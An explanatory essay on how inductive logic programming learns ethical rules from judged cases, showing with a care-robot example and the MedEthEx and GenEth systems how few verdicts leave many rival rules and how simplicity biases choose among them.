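# Why judged cases do not settle an ethical rule, and what happens when a learner picks the simplest one

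## How rules are learned from judged cases, and why many rule sets fit

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that can work out which of their available actions is ethically best. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) sorts the field's methods into two families. Top-down methods write a normative theory into the program, for instance Kant's categorical imperative. In bottom-up methods, the program forms an ethical model from what particular people do and judge.

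One bottom-up design learns rules from judged cases. A judged case is a description of a situation together with a person's verdict on it, such as "permitted" or "forbidden". The program searches for explicit rules that reproduce the verdicts in a list of judged cases. This design is appealing because people can often say what someone ought to have done in a particular case long before they can state a principle, and because anyone can read and criticise the rules the program produces.

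The list of judged cases is finite, so rules that agree on every case in it can disagree on the next one. The program still has to return one set of rules, and most programs return the shortest or least restricted rules that reproduce the verdicts. These may capture the obligation the judges had in mind, or they may capture an accidental correlate, a feature that went along with the verdict in the training cases without being the reason for it.

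### Examples, background knowledge and rules

Most programs that learn explicit rules in this way belong to inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning that produces sets of logical rules. Stephen Muggleton founded the field in 1991. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) describes the standard task, in which the user supplies positive examples (things the rules should make true), negative examples (things they should not make true) and background knowledge (what the program may assume about the examples).

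Their first illustration has four people in it. Alice and Bob build lego for a living, Claire and Dave are estate agents, Alice and Claire enjoy lego, and only Alice is happy. From these facts a learner can return the rule

`happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).`

which reads: A is happy if A is a lego builder and A enjoys lego. The part before the sign `:-` is the head of the rule. The part after it is the body, a list of conditions that must all hold. A rule set may contain several rules with the same head, and then it is enough to satisfy one of them. A condition may also begin with "not", which holds whenever the program cannot prove the thing that follows.

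That use of "not" relies on the closed-world assumption, under which anything the program cannot derive counts as false. A situation the rules don't cover therefore counts as forbidden if the rules define "permitted", and as permitted if they define "forbidden".

A rule set fits the cases when it makes every positive example true and no negative example true. Researchers call the first property completeness, the second consistency, and the rule set a hypothesis. Cropper and Dumančić test six candidate rules for the lego example. "Happy if a lego builder" fails because it wrongly implies that Bob is happy, "happy if an estate agent" fails because it does not imply that Alice is happy, and only the two-condition rule above fits.

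That uniqueness comes from the list of candidates, though. A learner that may use "not" can also write `happy(A) :- enjoys_lego(A), not estate_agent(A)`, which fits the same four people perfectly. The two rules are rivals, meaning that they fit the same cases but disagree on others. A nurse who enjoys lego is a separating case, since the new rule classifies her as happy and the first classifies her as unhappy.

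A learner writes rules using a vocabulary of available features and predicates, and the user usually adds further restrictions, such as a limit on how often a predicate may appear in a rule. Cropper and Dumančić call these restrictions a language bias. Without any restrictions, the space of possible rule sets is infinite, but too many may exclude the right rule set.

### A care robot with two judged cases

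Suppose a care robot needs a rule for when it may tell someone about a patient's medication. The engineers record three yes/no features of each situation: whether the person asking is a doctor, whether the patient has consented, and whether it is daytime. A judge considers two situations. In the first, a doctor asks in the daytime and the patient has consented, and the judge permits the robot to tell. In the second, all three features are absent, and the judge forbids it.

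Three yes/no features make eight possible situations, so two judged cases leave six without a verdict. Each of the six could receive either verdict, which gives $2^6 = 64$ complete assignments of verdicts that agree with the judge on both cases. With $n$ features and $k$ different situations judged, the count is $2^{2^n-k}$. Every new verdict halves the number, but with ten features and a hundred different situations judged, $2^{924}$ assignments still fit.

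A learner that looks for a short rule will immediately find three that fit both cases, each with one condition: "permitted if the person is a doctor", "permitted if the patient consented" and "permitted if it is daytime".

| Doctor | Consent | Daytime | Judge | If doctor | If consent | If daytime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| no | no | no | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
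| yes | yes | no | – | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| yes | no | yes | – | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| no | yes | yes | – | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| yes | no | no | – | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| no | yes | no | – | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| no | no | yes | – | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |

The three rules do not all give the same verdict in any of the six unjudged situations. Every new situation the robot can meet is therefore a separating case, and the two judgments give no reason to prefer one rule over another.

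Longer rules also fit. Any non-empty combination of the three features can be the body of a rule, which gives seven single rules, the longest being "permitted if doctor and consent and daytime". A learner that can combine these rules but can't use "not" can express 18 of the 64 assignments. The other 46 need "not", because each includes a situation where adding doctor, consent or daytime turns a permission into a prohibition.

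Dyoub and her co-authors argue that ILP has an advantage over standard statistical learning. Statistical learning finds correlations, which do not reveal why things turn out as they do, whereas in a learned logical rule the body causes the head. The robot example makes this hard to accept as it stands. "Permitted if it is daytime" has the same logical form as "permitted if the patient consented", and the same two cases support both rules equally well, yet hardly anyone would think that daylight makes the disclosure all right. Their claim that people can read and adjust such rules is much more convincing, because a nurse who sees "daytime" in the robot's rule can object to it. But she has to see the rule and know what is wrong with it, which the learner cannot do for her.

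### What a third case removes

The judge next considers a doctor who asks in the daytime without the patient's consent, and the verdict is "forbidden". This leaves 32 of the 64 assignments. Of the seven single rules, the three that leave out consent ("doctor", "daytime", and "doctor and daytime") would permit this request, so they no longer fit. The other four still fit: "consent", "doctor and consent", "consent and daytime", and all three conditions together.

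Among rule sets without "not", the effect is stronger, and the number that fit falls from 18 to 5. In a language without "not", taking features away from a forbidden situation can never make it permitted. Because of this restriction, the verdict on the doctor by day also settles two situations that no one judged, the doctor by night and the daytime visitor who is not a doctor, both without consent.

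"Consent" is now the only one-condition rule left, so a learner that picks the shortest rule will choose it. Whether it is the right rule depends on what the judge had in mind. If the hospital allows disclosure only to doctors, and only with consent, the intended rule is "doctor and consent", and the robot will give the wrong verdict whenever a patient has agreed to let a neighbour know. Two more verdicts would rule out the other four rules that still fit: "permitted" for a doctor with consent at night, and "forbidden" for a neighbour with consent by day. But a judge who had only seen cases involving doctors would have had no occasion to give the second.

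### Fewest conditions, greatest generality, best compression

More than one rule set usually fits the cases, so every learner needs another way to choose. Cropper and Dumančić report that most systems look for the smallest rule set but measure size differently. Metagol counts rules, ILASP counts literals (the head and each condition count as one literal), and Progol uses description length. After two cases in the robot example, a learner that counts rules finds a seven-way tie, because each of the seven candidates is one rule. Counting literals reduces the tie to three.

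*Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) gives a simple formal version of the preference for the *fewest conditions*. The learner minimises a cost function with two parts in strict order, first the number of training cases that the rule set gets wrong, then the number of literals. Shortness therefore only breaks ties between rule sets that make the same number of mistakes. In *Low Size-Complexity Inductive Logic Programming*, Turney describes a challenge "to the international computing community" to find the smallest Prolog programs for classifying trains, a problem that Ryszard Michalski had proposed twenty years earlier, and reports that his own entry won a prize.

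Other learners favour the *most general* rule. One rule set is more general than another when everything that follows from the second also follows from the first. Top-down systems such as FOIL and TILDE begin with a rule that covers too much and add conditions until it stops covering negative examples, so their final rules tend to have few restrictions. For the robot, the search starts at "always permitted", which the forbidden case rules out. Adding any one of the three conditions excludes that case. Generality does not determine which of the three resulting rules to pick, because none of them covers everything that another covers.

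If the learner may use several rules at once, the most general rule set that fits the two original cases contains all three one-condition rules, and a robot that follows it tells in seven of the eight situations. The result also depends on which word the rules define. If the engineers had asked for a definition of "forbidden" from the same verdicts, the most general answer would be "forbidden if not a doctor, or if there is no consent, or if it is not daytime", and the robot would keep silent in seven of the eight situations.

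Some systems search in the opposite direction. Golem starts from the positive examples and computes their least general generalisation, the most specific rule that covers them all. When features are yes/no and rules cannot use "not", this means keeping the conditions that all the permitted cases share. With one permitted case, every condition stays, and the robot tells only when a doctor asks by day with consent. If a second permitted case happens at night, Golem drops "daytime" and keeps "doctor and consent".

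The third preference is for the *best compression*. It comes from the principle of minimum description length, which *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles* (2025) states as minimising $L(h) + L(E \mid h)$: the length of the rules $h$ plus the length of the examples $E$ once $h$ is available to encode them. In practice the second term is the cost of listing the exceptions. The ILP system Popper, in the version that *HyDI* (2026) uses to classify chemical compounds, minimises

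$$cost(h) = size(h) + FN(h) + FP(h)$$

where $FN$ (false negatives) counts the positive examples that the rules miss and $FP$ (false positives) counts the negative examples that they wrongly cover. Unlike the preference for the fewest conditions, this one lets a learner give up a verdict in exchange for a shorter rule. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) compares a rule set of seven literals that fits all four of its examples with one of three literals that fits only three of them. Size plus exceptions comes to 7 for the first and 4 for the second, so the rule set with a mistake in it wins.

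It makes sense to allow this because training verdicts contain errors, and a learner that must fit every verdict will write special clauses for the errors. In the extreme, it memorises its examples and, as the same paper points out, returns "false" for everything outside the training set.

But the formula gives odd results when there are few cases. On the robot's three judged cases, "permitted if consent" scores 2, for the head and one condition. An empty rule set, under which the robot never tells anyone anything, scores 1, for the single permitted case it misses. The lower score wins, so the formula prefers the empty set. Now suppose there are ten permitted cases, all with a doctor, consent and daylight, along with the same two forbidden cases and a third, in which the robot would tell a neighbour in the daytime with the patient's consent. "Doctor and consent" matches every verdict and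 scores 3. "Doctor" alone and "consent" alone each score 2 plus one exception, which is also 3. The formula therefore doesn't favour the rule that matches every verdict over two rules that each get one case wrong.

This matters in a moral setting because the odd verdict may be a slip, or it may be the one case that shows what the obligation is. *HyDI* gives the two kinds of error separate weights, $size(h) + \alpha FN(h) + \beta FP(h)$, and setting $\beta = 2$ breaks the tie above in favour of "doctor and consent". But someone has to choose the weights, and in doing so decides how much worse it is to disclose wrongly than to stay silent wrongly.

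Cropper and Dumančić describe other criteria. By default, the system Aleph scores a rule by the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative ones. FastLAS lets the user supply the scoring function, and Metaopt looks for programs that run fast, even if they are longer. Hocquette and Cropper compare seven standard cost functions in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* and call the choice among them a key open question. Researchers also disagree about whether short rules predict well.

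None of these criteria guarantees a single best rule set. In *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space*, a rule set is optimal when no other has a lower cost, so any number can be optimal at once, and which one the user sees depends on the order in which the program searched. Many ties are harmless because the tied rule sets are logically equivalent. In *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming*, Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo (2026) observe that a space of rule sets contains many such duplicates, and by skipping them they cut some solving times from over an hour to 17 seconds.

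*Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (2025) has a small example of such duplicates. On one task, one learner returned "a", "d" and "b if a", while another returned "a", "b" and "d" outright. Since "a" always holds in both, so does "b", and no new case could separate them. The tie among "doctor", "consent" and "daytime" is harmful because the choice among them changes what the robot does.

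### Length depends on the vocabulary

After the third case, the learner preferred "consent" to "doctor and consent" because it has one condition fewer. Suppose the hospital's engineers had added a definition to the background knowledge: a request is *authorised* when a doctor makes it and the patient has consented. "Permitted if authorised" would then tie with "permitted if consent" at one condition each, although the judged cases are the same. The two rules give different answers whenever the patient has consented to a request from someone who is not a doctor, by day or by night.

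The saving depends on whether the learner is given the definition. A definition in the background knowledge adds nothing to the size of the learned rules. If the learner has to invent the word, which ILP calls predicate invention, the definition counts towards the total, and here "authorised" would raise the size from three literals to five. An invented word reduces the total only when the rules use it more than once. Cropper and Dumančić give the example of grandparents. A learner that knows only "mother" and "father" needs four rules and 12 literals to cover the four kinds of grandparent. A learner that invents a predicate for "mother or father", which a human reader would call "parent", needs three rules and, counted the same way, 7 literals.

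The rule a learner picks can depend on whether a feature is recorded as a word or its opposite. *Best-Effort Inductive Logic Programming via Fine-grained Cost-based Hypothesis Generation* (2017) describes a learner that assigns an adjustable penalty to each element of a rule. By default, a plain condition adds 1 and a negated condition adds 2, with a further penalty when a rule uses more than two variables, so some rules with one condition have the same total as others with three. Under those penalties, the robot's "daytime" rule ties with "doctor" and "consent". If the engineers had recorded *night* instead, the same rule would read "permitted if not night", have a penalty of 2, and lose to the other two.

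Leaving a relevant word out of the case descriptions does more damage than choosing a word badly. If no one had recorded consent, the judge's first and third cases would have identical descriptions (a doctor, by day) but opposite verdicts. No rule set would then fit both cases, and a learner that tolerates errors would treat one of the verdicts as a mistake.

### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called an object *grue* if it is observed before some future time *t* and is green, or is not observed before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well. The two claims are equally short, but they imply different colours for every emerald first observed after *t*.

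Anyone can make up such a word for the robot. For example, a request could be called *cleared* if it comes before next January and the patient has consented, or if it comes later and the person asking is a doctor. The rule "permitted if cleared" fits the three judged cases and has one condition. Each of the 64 assignments that fit the original two cases could have its own name in the same way, and in a vocabulary with all 64 names, each would be a one-condition rule. A preference for short rules would then not favor any of them. It can favor one rule over another only because someone has already decided which words count as a single condition.

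The obvious objection is that "grue" refers to a date and "green" does not. Speaks (2006), in his lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, lists this first among the proposed diagnoses, ahead of restrictions on how a predicate may be defined and the idea that grue is an unnatural property. Goodman replied that which words need a date in their definitions depends on which words a speaker starts with. An object is *bleen*, the reverse of grue, if it is blue and observed before *t*, or green and not observed before *t*. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before *t*, and bleen otherwise", which refers to the date.

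Goodman's own solution, the best-known reply to the riddle, is that "green" is *entrenched*. People have often used it to extend what they observed to new cases, and they have hardly ever used "grue" that way. In his view, when two hypotheses conflict, the one with the better entrenched predicate should win. This fits his general view of justification, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* describes as a back-and-forth adjustment between the inferences people accept and the rules they accept. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, an article that Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, holds that the theory is no more adequate than the rival solutions Goodman had rejected.

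For programs that learn from judged cases, entrenchment describes what happens in practice fairly well. Engineers fill the background knowledge with words that people already use, and they never include "cleared". This excludes the outlandish rival rules but does much less to exclude the ordinary ones, since "doctor", "consent" and "daytime" are all well entrenched.

Goodman had also described a difficulty close to this second one in his criticism of Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to recover qualities such as colours purely from which experiences resemble one another. Goodman pointed out that this method cannot find green if green only ever appears together with black, and he called this the difficulty of constant companionship. The robot's first two cases have the same problem, because the doctor, the consent and the daylight are either all present or all absent. The case of the doctor who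 comes by day without consent separates consent from the other two, but the learner has that case only because a judge happened to consider it.

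## Medical advice: a principle learned from four cases

The care robot was an invented example, but MedEthEx is a real program. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how it advises health workers on one dilemma, which arises when a competent adult patient refuses a treatment the worker has recommended. The worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. This dilemma is small enough to list every situation that can arise in it. MedEthEx learned a rule for choosing between the two options from four judged cases.

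### Duties that can be overridden

The team consisted of two computer scientists and a philosopher, Susan Leigh Anderson. Their first program, Jeremy, followed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. It estimated the pleasure and displeasure each action would cause and chose the one with the highest total. They gave up utilitarianism as a complete theory because maximising the total can favour killing one person for the sake of several others.

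They turned instead to W. D. Ross, who argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, returning favours and not causing harm. Each is a *prima facie* duty, which a person should fulfil unless a stronger duty overrides it on that occasion. Anderson and Anderson (2009), in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, give the example of someone who has promised to clean their parents' gutters today. A friend whose car has broken down then rings to ask for a lift, and mentions that she is owed a favour. Ross thought that only intuition could settle such a conflict. Anderson and Anderson object that people's intuitions tend to favour whichever duty suits them, and that a machine has no intuition to consult.

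For medicine, the team used the four principles of the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: respect for the patient's autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing or allowing harm), beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare) and justice. They left justice out of the dilemma. A patient's refusal counts as fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear. The principles don't determine when a worker should question a refusal that falls short of this, so the program had to learn it.

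### Eighteen cases, four of them judged

MedEthEx describes each action by three whole numbers, one per duty, from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the greatest satisfaction), with 0 for a duty that is not involved. If refusing the treatment would lead to severe harm, accepting the refusal scores −2 on nonmaleficence and trying again scores +2. For some harm the scores are −1 and +1, and for no harm both are 0. Beneficence is scored the same way, based on how much improvement in quality of life the patient would lose.

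On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. No action in the dilemma scores −2, though the scale allows it, because the team would not force a patient to take a treatment (Anderson and Anderson, 2015, *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent*). With three levels of harm, three of lost benefit and two kinds of refusal, there are 18 possible cases.

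The team gave the program four of them.

1. A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. His decision is fully autonomous, and the worker should accept it.
2. A patient refuses a medicine that would only relieve some symptoms of a virus, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The decision is not fully autonomous, but so little is at stake that the worker should accept it.
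3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. The worker should try again.
4. A patient refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, which has damaged his career and social life. His doctor believes that depression explains the refusal. The worker should try again.

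The program uses the *duty differential*, which is one action's score on a duty minus the other's. In the first case, accepting scores −2 on nonmaleficence and trying again scores +2, so the differential for accepting is −4.

| Case | Right action | Its scores (harm, benefit, autonomy) | Scores of the other action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | −4, −4, 3 |
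| 2 | accept | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −2, 2 |
| 3 | try again | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | 2, 2, −2 |
| 4 | try again | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | 0, 4, −2 |

Each verdict also gives a negative example when the two actions are swapped. If accepting is better than trying again in case 1, then trying again is not better than accepting, so the differentials (4, 4, −3) must not satisfy the rule. The learner therefore has four positive and four negative examples. Each differential can range from −4 to 4, so there are $9^3 = 729$ possible triples, but only a few occur in this dilemma.

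Subtracting the scores loses some information. When a refusal is fully autonomous, accepting it scores +2 on autonomy and trying again scores −1, a difference of 3. When a refusal is not fully autonomous, accepting it scores +1 and forcing treatment would score −2, which is also a difference of 3. A rule written in differentials has to treat these two situations alike, although most people would see an important distinction between talking to a patient and overpowering one.

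Anderson and colleagues used inductive logic programming because they thought fixed numerical weights could not express how the duties relate. The four cases support this view, by this report's own arithmetic. In case 3, a lead of 2 on harm and 2 on benefit outweighs a deficit of 2 on autonomy. With fixed weights, doubling all three differences can't change the result, so a lead of 4 on both harm and benefit would outweigh a deficit of 4 on autonomy, and therefore also a deficit of 3. But case 1 has leads of 4 and a deficit of 3, and there autonomy takes priority.

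### From the most general rule to four clauses

Like FOIL and TILDE, the learner starts from the most general rule, that every action is better than every other. It narrows the rule by adding new clauses or lower bounds on the differentials. The following steps are a reconstruction, in which each bound rises only as far as necessary.

After case 1, the rule must cover the positive example (−4, −4, 3) and exclude the negative example (4, 4, −3). The positive example has the lowest possible values for harm and benefit, so only a lower bound on autonomy can exclude the negative one, and the lowest bound that does so is −2. Under this rule, one action is better than another unless it is worse on autonomy by 3 or more. Case 2 adds the negative example (0, 2, −2), which raises the bound to −1.

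Case 3 breaks this simple rule. Its negative example, (−2, −2, 2), satisfies the rule, and the only way to exclude it without losing case 1 is to raise the autonomy bound to 3. Case 2 then no longer satisfies the rule and needs a clause of its own, and so does case 3. Case 4 adds one more bound to the clause for case 2, as well as a fourth clause. The result is exactly the set that Anderson and colleagues published. One action is better than another if its differentials satisfy any one of these clauses:

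| Clause | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | 3 or more |
| 2 | −1 or more | −3 or more | −1 or more |
| 3 | 1 or more | any | −2 or more |
| 4 | any | 3 or more | −2 or more |

In the team's English version, a worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. The team believes ethicists had followed this principle without ever stating it, and reports that it gives the right answer in the 14 cases the program had not seen.

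### What the four verdicts leave open

That result is stronger evidence that the learner found the judges' principle if there were few other ways to complete the list.

If any case can have either verdict, there are $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ ways to assign verdicts to the 14 unjudged cases, all of which agree with the four judgments (own arithmetic). Most of them are absurd. In some, the worker would accept a refusal when severe harm is likely and try again when the harm is slight, with everything else the same.

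We can remove them with the modest assumption that a better score on a duty never counts against an action. Anderson and colleagues call this a commonsense inference, and it is built into the learner's vocabulary, because a clause made only of lower bounds cannot reject an action for doing better. Case 1 then settles the other eight fully autonomous refusals. If the worker should accept such a refusal when the harm and the lost benefit are both at their worst, the worker should also accept it when less is at stake. Case 2 settles the refusal that isn't fully autonomous but has no consequences. Case 3 settles the three cases in which the refusal isn't fully autonomous and the harm and the lost benefit are at least as great as in case 3.

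So 12 of the 14 verdicts follow from the four judgments and the assumption (own arithmetic). Any learner that respects the assumption gets these 12 right, whichever rules it prefers. The other two cases stay open. In both, the refusal is not fully autonomous, accepting it would lead to some or severe harm, and the treatment would not improve the patient's quality of life. For example, a false rumour might lead a patient to refuse a preventive treatment that would protect him from an illness but not improve his daily life.

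If a worker should try again when there is some harm, the worker should also try again when the harm is severe, so three combinations of verdicts on the two cases remain. For each combination, the last column of the table gives the fewest bounds that a rule set in MedEthEx's language needs to reproduce it and the four judgments (own calculation).

| Some harm, no lost benefit | Severe harm, no lost benefit | Fewest bounds |
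|---|---|---|
| try again | try again | 8 |
| accept | try again | 14 |
| accept | accept | 11 |

The simplicity bias therefore decided both cases. In case 3, which made the learner add a clause about harm, the patient would also have lost some benefit. The learner needed a bound on harm to exclude the reverse of case 2 but didn't need one on benefit, so it left benefit out. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other rule sets could cover the positive cases, and that three of the four clauses reflect the program's "bias toward constraining the fewest number of duty differentials".

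The ethicists' verdicts, as the team reports them, agree with the shortest rule in both open cases, so the bias toward the shortest rule led to the intended obligation here. But only one of the 14 correct answers tested that bias, the one for the case with some harm and no lost benefit. The verdict on severe harm follows from that answer.

A rival rule also fits all four judged cases. Under it, the worker should try again whenever the refusal isn't fully autonomous and the levels of harm and lost benefit, each from 0 to 2, add up to 2 or more. The totals are 1 in case 2 and 2 in cases 3 and 4. This rule differs from the published principle on only one of the 18 cases (own arithmetic), but it gives harm and benefit the same weight. Anderson and colleagues say that their principle supports Ross's view that violations of nonmaleficence matter more than violations of beneficence. The four training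 cases do not support this, because they are also consistent with giving harm and benefit equal weight. The support comes from the further verdict that some harm is enough on its own, which the learner guessed before the ethicists confirmed it.

The rival rule needs 14 bounds only because the vocabulary has no term for a sum. If the background knowledge included a feature called "total loss", the rival would be shorter than the published rule.

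Changing one of the four training cases would have removed the uncertainty. If case 3 had involved some harm but no loss in quality of life, with the same verdict, the four judgments and the assumption would have settled all 18 cases (own arithmetic). The learner would still have returned the same clauses. The chemotherapy patient is the more natural example, since an early death usually involves both harm and the loss of good months, but that is also why his case could not show which of the two mattered.

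### Sixty-four shortest rule sets

More than one of the shortest rule sets fits the four cases. The published principle has eight bounds, and no rule set in the same language fits the cases with fewer (own arithmetic). But some of the eight bounds can change and the rule set will still fit. Clause 3 works with a harm bound of 1 or 2, because the positive example has a differential of 2 and the negative example it must exclude has 0. Clause 4 works with a benefit bound of 3 or 4. In clause 2, the harm bound can be −1 or 0, the benefit bound −3 or −2, and the autonomy bound anything from −1 to 2. Clause 1 allows only one value. That gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 4 = 64$ rule sets with eight bounds each.

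All 64 principles give the same verdicts on all 18 cases. In this dilemma, the two actions have equal and opposite scores on harm and benefit, so those differentials are always even, and a bound of 1 has the same effect as a bound of 2. Adding the other 14 verdicts to the training set would therefore not eliminate any of the 64.

The 64 principles do differ elsewhere. The published one takes the lowest value for every bound, so it is the most general, and it covers 440 of the 729 triples. The least general covers 339 of those 440, so the two disagree on 101 (own arithmetic).

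Those triples matter once someone uses the principle outside the dilemma it came from, as the team did with EthEl, their system for elderly care. EthEl decides when to remind a patient to take medication and when to notify an overseer, usually a doctor, that the patient has ignored the reminders. It uses the principle from MedEthEx, with notifying in place of trying again. The overseer enters the greatest harm a missed dose could do and the number of hours until that harm occurs, and EthEl raises the duty levels as time passes.

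Suppose a missed dose does severe harm after eight hours, the levels rise evenly and can take fractional values, and the autonomy differential is the same as in case 3. The harm differential then climbs from 0 to 4 over the eight hours. EthEl notifies the overseer after two hours with the published bound of 1, and after four hours with a bound of 2 (own arithmetic). Both bounds fit the judged cases equally well, and no ethicist had expressed a view on which delay was right.

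The most general choice also falls short of the team's own requirement that an ethical theory be consistent, meaning that it never makes the same action both right and wrong in the same circumstances. The published principle is consistent on the 18 cases but not on all 729 triples. In 151 of them, it ranks each of the two actions above the other (own arithmetic). For example, suppose two actions respect the patient's wishes equally, but the first prevents severe harm and gives up a great improvement in the patient's life, while the second does the opposite. Clause 3 ranks the first action higher, and clause 4 ranks the second higher.

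The least general of the 64 has 30 such triples, but it leaves 81 in which neither action is better, whereas the published principle always ranks at least one action as better. So the more general principle leaves fewer triples undecided but contradicts itself in more of them. A designer might prefer either fault, since a program can pass a case on to a doctor whether it has no answer or two. The four verdicts give no reason to prefer one fault over the other, so the choice came from the learner's bias.

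### Two published principles with the same English summary

The team published another version of the principle in the same year, in the conference paper *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), after training the program on five cases of the same dilemma. The English summary and the verdicts on the 18 cases are the same in both papers, but the formal rules differ on 124 of the 729 triples (own arithmetic).

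The disagreement is strangest for an action that beats the alternative by 4 on harm, 4 on benefit and 2 on autonomy. This action prevents severe harm, greatly improves the patient's life and better respects the patient's wishes. The four-case rule ranks it ahead by clause 3 or clause 4, but the five-case rule, read literally, does not.

The reason is that the two rules treat a duty that counts against the better action differently. In the four-case rule, a bound of −2 on autonomy allows any value of −2 or higher, including values in the action's favour. The corresponding condition in the five-case rule holds only if autonomy counts against the action or is neutral. An action that also does better on autonomy therefore fails the condition, and it falls short of the lead of 3 that would be enough by itself.

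Presumably no one on the team believed that respecting a patient's wishes could make a good action worse. The condition fits every judged case because, in this dilemma, autonomy always counts against trying again. It is an unusual accidental correlate because it concerns the form of the rule instead of a feature of the patients.

This also qualifies the argument that people can read and correct logical rules. A doctor who read the English sentence in either paper would find nothing wrong with it and would not learn that the two programs could behave differently. To notice the problem, she would have to read the clauses and test them on actions that never arise when a patient refuses treatment.

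### The defence from reflective equilibrium

Anderson and colleagues concede that the region covered by clause 2 is "somewhat speculative", since it extends well below the values of the case that produced it. They hold that a program may treat an unexplored region as positive until a counterexample turns up, and should then change the clause.

This approach comes from John Rawls, who in 1951 described a method that philosophers now call *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts from confident judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that would explain them, tests the principles on further cases, and revises until principles and judgments agree. Goodman's account of how people justify their inferences, described earlier, has the same back-and-forth. In MedEthEx, the ethicist judges the cases and the learner proposes principles to explain them. If the ethicist finds a positive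 case that the clauses miss, or a negative case that they cover, the learner adjusts the clauses.

The defence works well inside the dilemma. There are only 18 cases, so an ethicist can check every one and would have caught the one real guess if it had been wrong. The defence works less well for the 64 tied rule sets, because no case of a refused treatment can distinguish between them. Before the revision Rawls had in mind could start, someone would have to notice that the principle was now deciding a different kind of question, such as how many hours to wait before calling a doctor. The learner returns only one of the tied rule sets, so the ethicist has no list of the cases worth asking about.

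The method also depends on the judgments themselves. For MedEthEx, they came from a discussion of similar cases by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the team's own ethicist, whose views the team says reflect a general consensus. This ethicist therefore helped both to design the duties and the scale and to judge the result. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) argue that intuitions are a poor foundation for such a system. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details influenced people's moral intuitions, and a review of research that they argue makes it plausible that professional ethicists are no more reliable than anyone else.

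Their more specific objection concerns a case like those EthEl handles, in which a patient refuses a medicine that would make him a little more comfortable. The team's verdict is that the system should not notify the overseer, out of respect for the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim looked for a justification in Buchanan and Brock's book and found only expert opinion. On Hooker and Kim's account, one person violates another's autonomy by interfering with something the other has a coherent plan to do, and telling an overseer about a missed dose does not by itself interfere with anything. It would if the patient lost privileges as a result, but even that would be acceptable if he had given informed consent to it beforehand.

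Even someone who rejects this theory of autonomy can see the difficulty it creates for the learner. MedEthEx's three numbers do not record whether a patient agreed to such an arrangement. If the ethicist's verdict depends on that agreement, MedEthEx lacks information it needs, just as the care robot would if no one had recorded consent.

Anderson and Anderson respond that when two dilemmas have the same scores but ethicists recommend different actions, either one dilemma has a relevant feature that nobody has recorded, or the scale needs more levels. They planned a system that would work out such features in conversation with an ethicist, and they would keep machines out of matters on which ethicists disagree. This makes the vocabulary open to revision as well as the rule, but only a clash between verdicts prompts the revision. If every patient in the training cases had consented, or none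 had, cases with the same scores would have the same verdicts, and the ethicist would have no reason to mention consent.

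## Assisted driving: a rule about collisions learned from a case about harm

Anderson and Anderson later built GenEth, a program that works out the relevant features in conversation with an ethicist. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) reports principles for four kinds of dilemma: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. For assisted driving, it gives the scores of every training case and the principle the program had reached after four of the six cases. We can therefore work out which other rules fit those four cases just as well, then use the last two to see which rule was right.

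### Features that arrive with the cases

MedEthEx started with three duties and a fixed scale, but GenEth starts with neither. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, then describes a case by giving its ethically relevant features, how strongly each is present, and which action is preferable. The program infers a duty from each feature, which is to maximise the feature if the preferable action has it and to minimise it if the other action does.

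Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH*, an earlier paper on the same program, uses medication reminders to show how these guesses can go wrong. In the first case, a missed dose would harm the patient, so the system should notify the overseer, and GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm. In the second case, the dose would only make the patient a little more comfortable and he doesn't want it, so the system should not notify. Because the preferable action here is the one that lacks the benefit, GenEth proposes a duty to minimise benefit.

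A duty to deprive patients of comfort fits that judgment perfectly, but the correlation is accidental. GenEth asks the ethicist to confirm each duty it infers. When the ethicist rejects this one, the program finds that none of its existing features favours the preferable action, so it prompts the ethicist for one that does. The ethicist supplies respect for autonomy.

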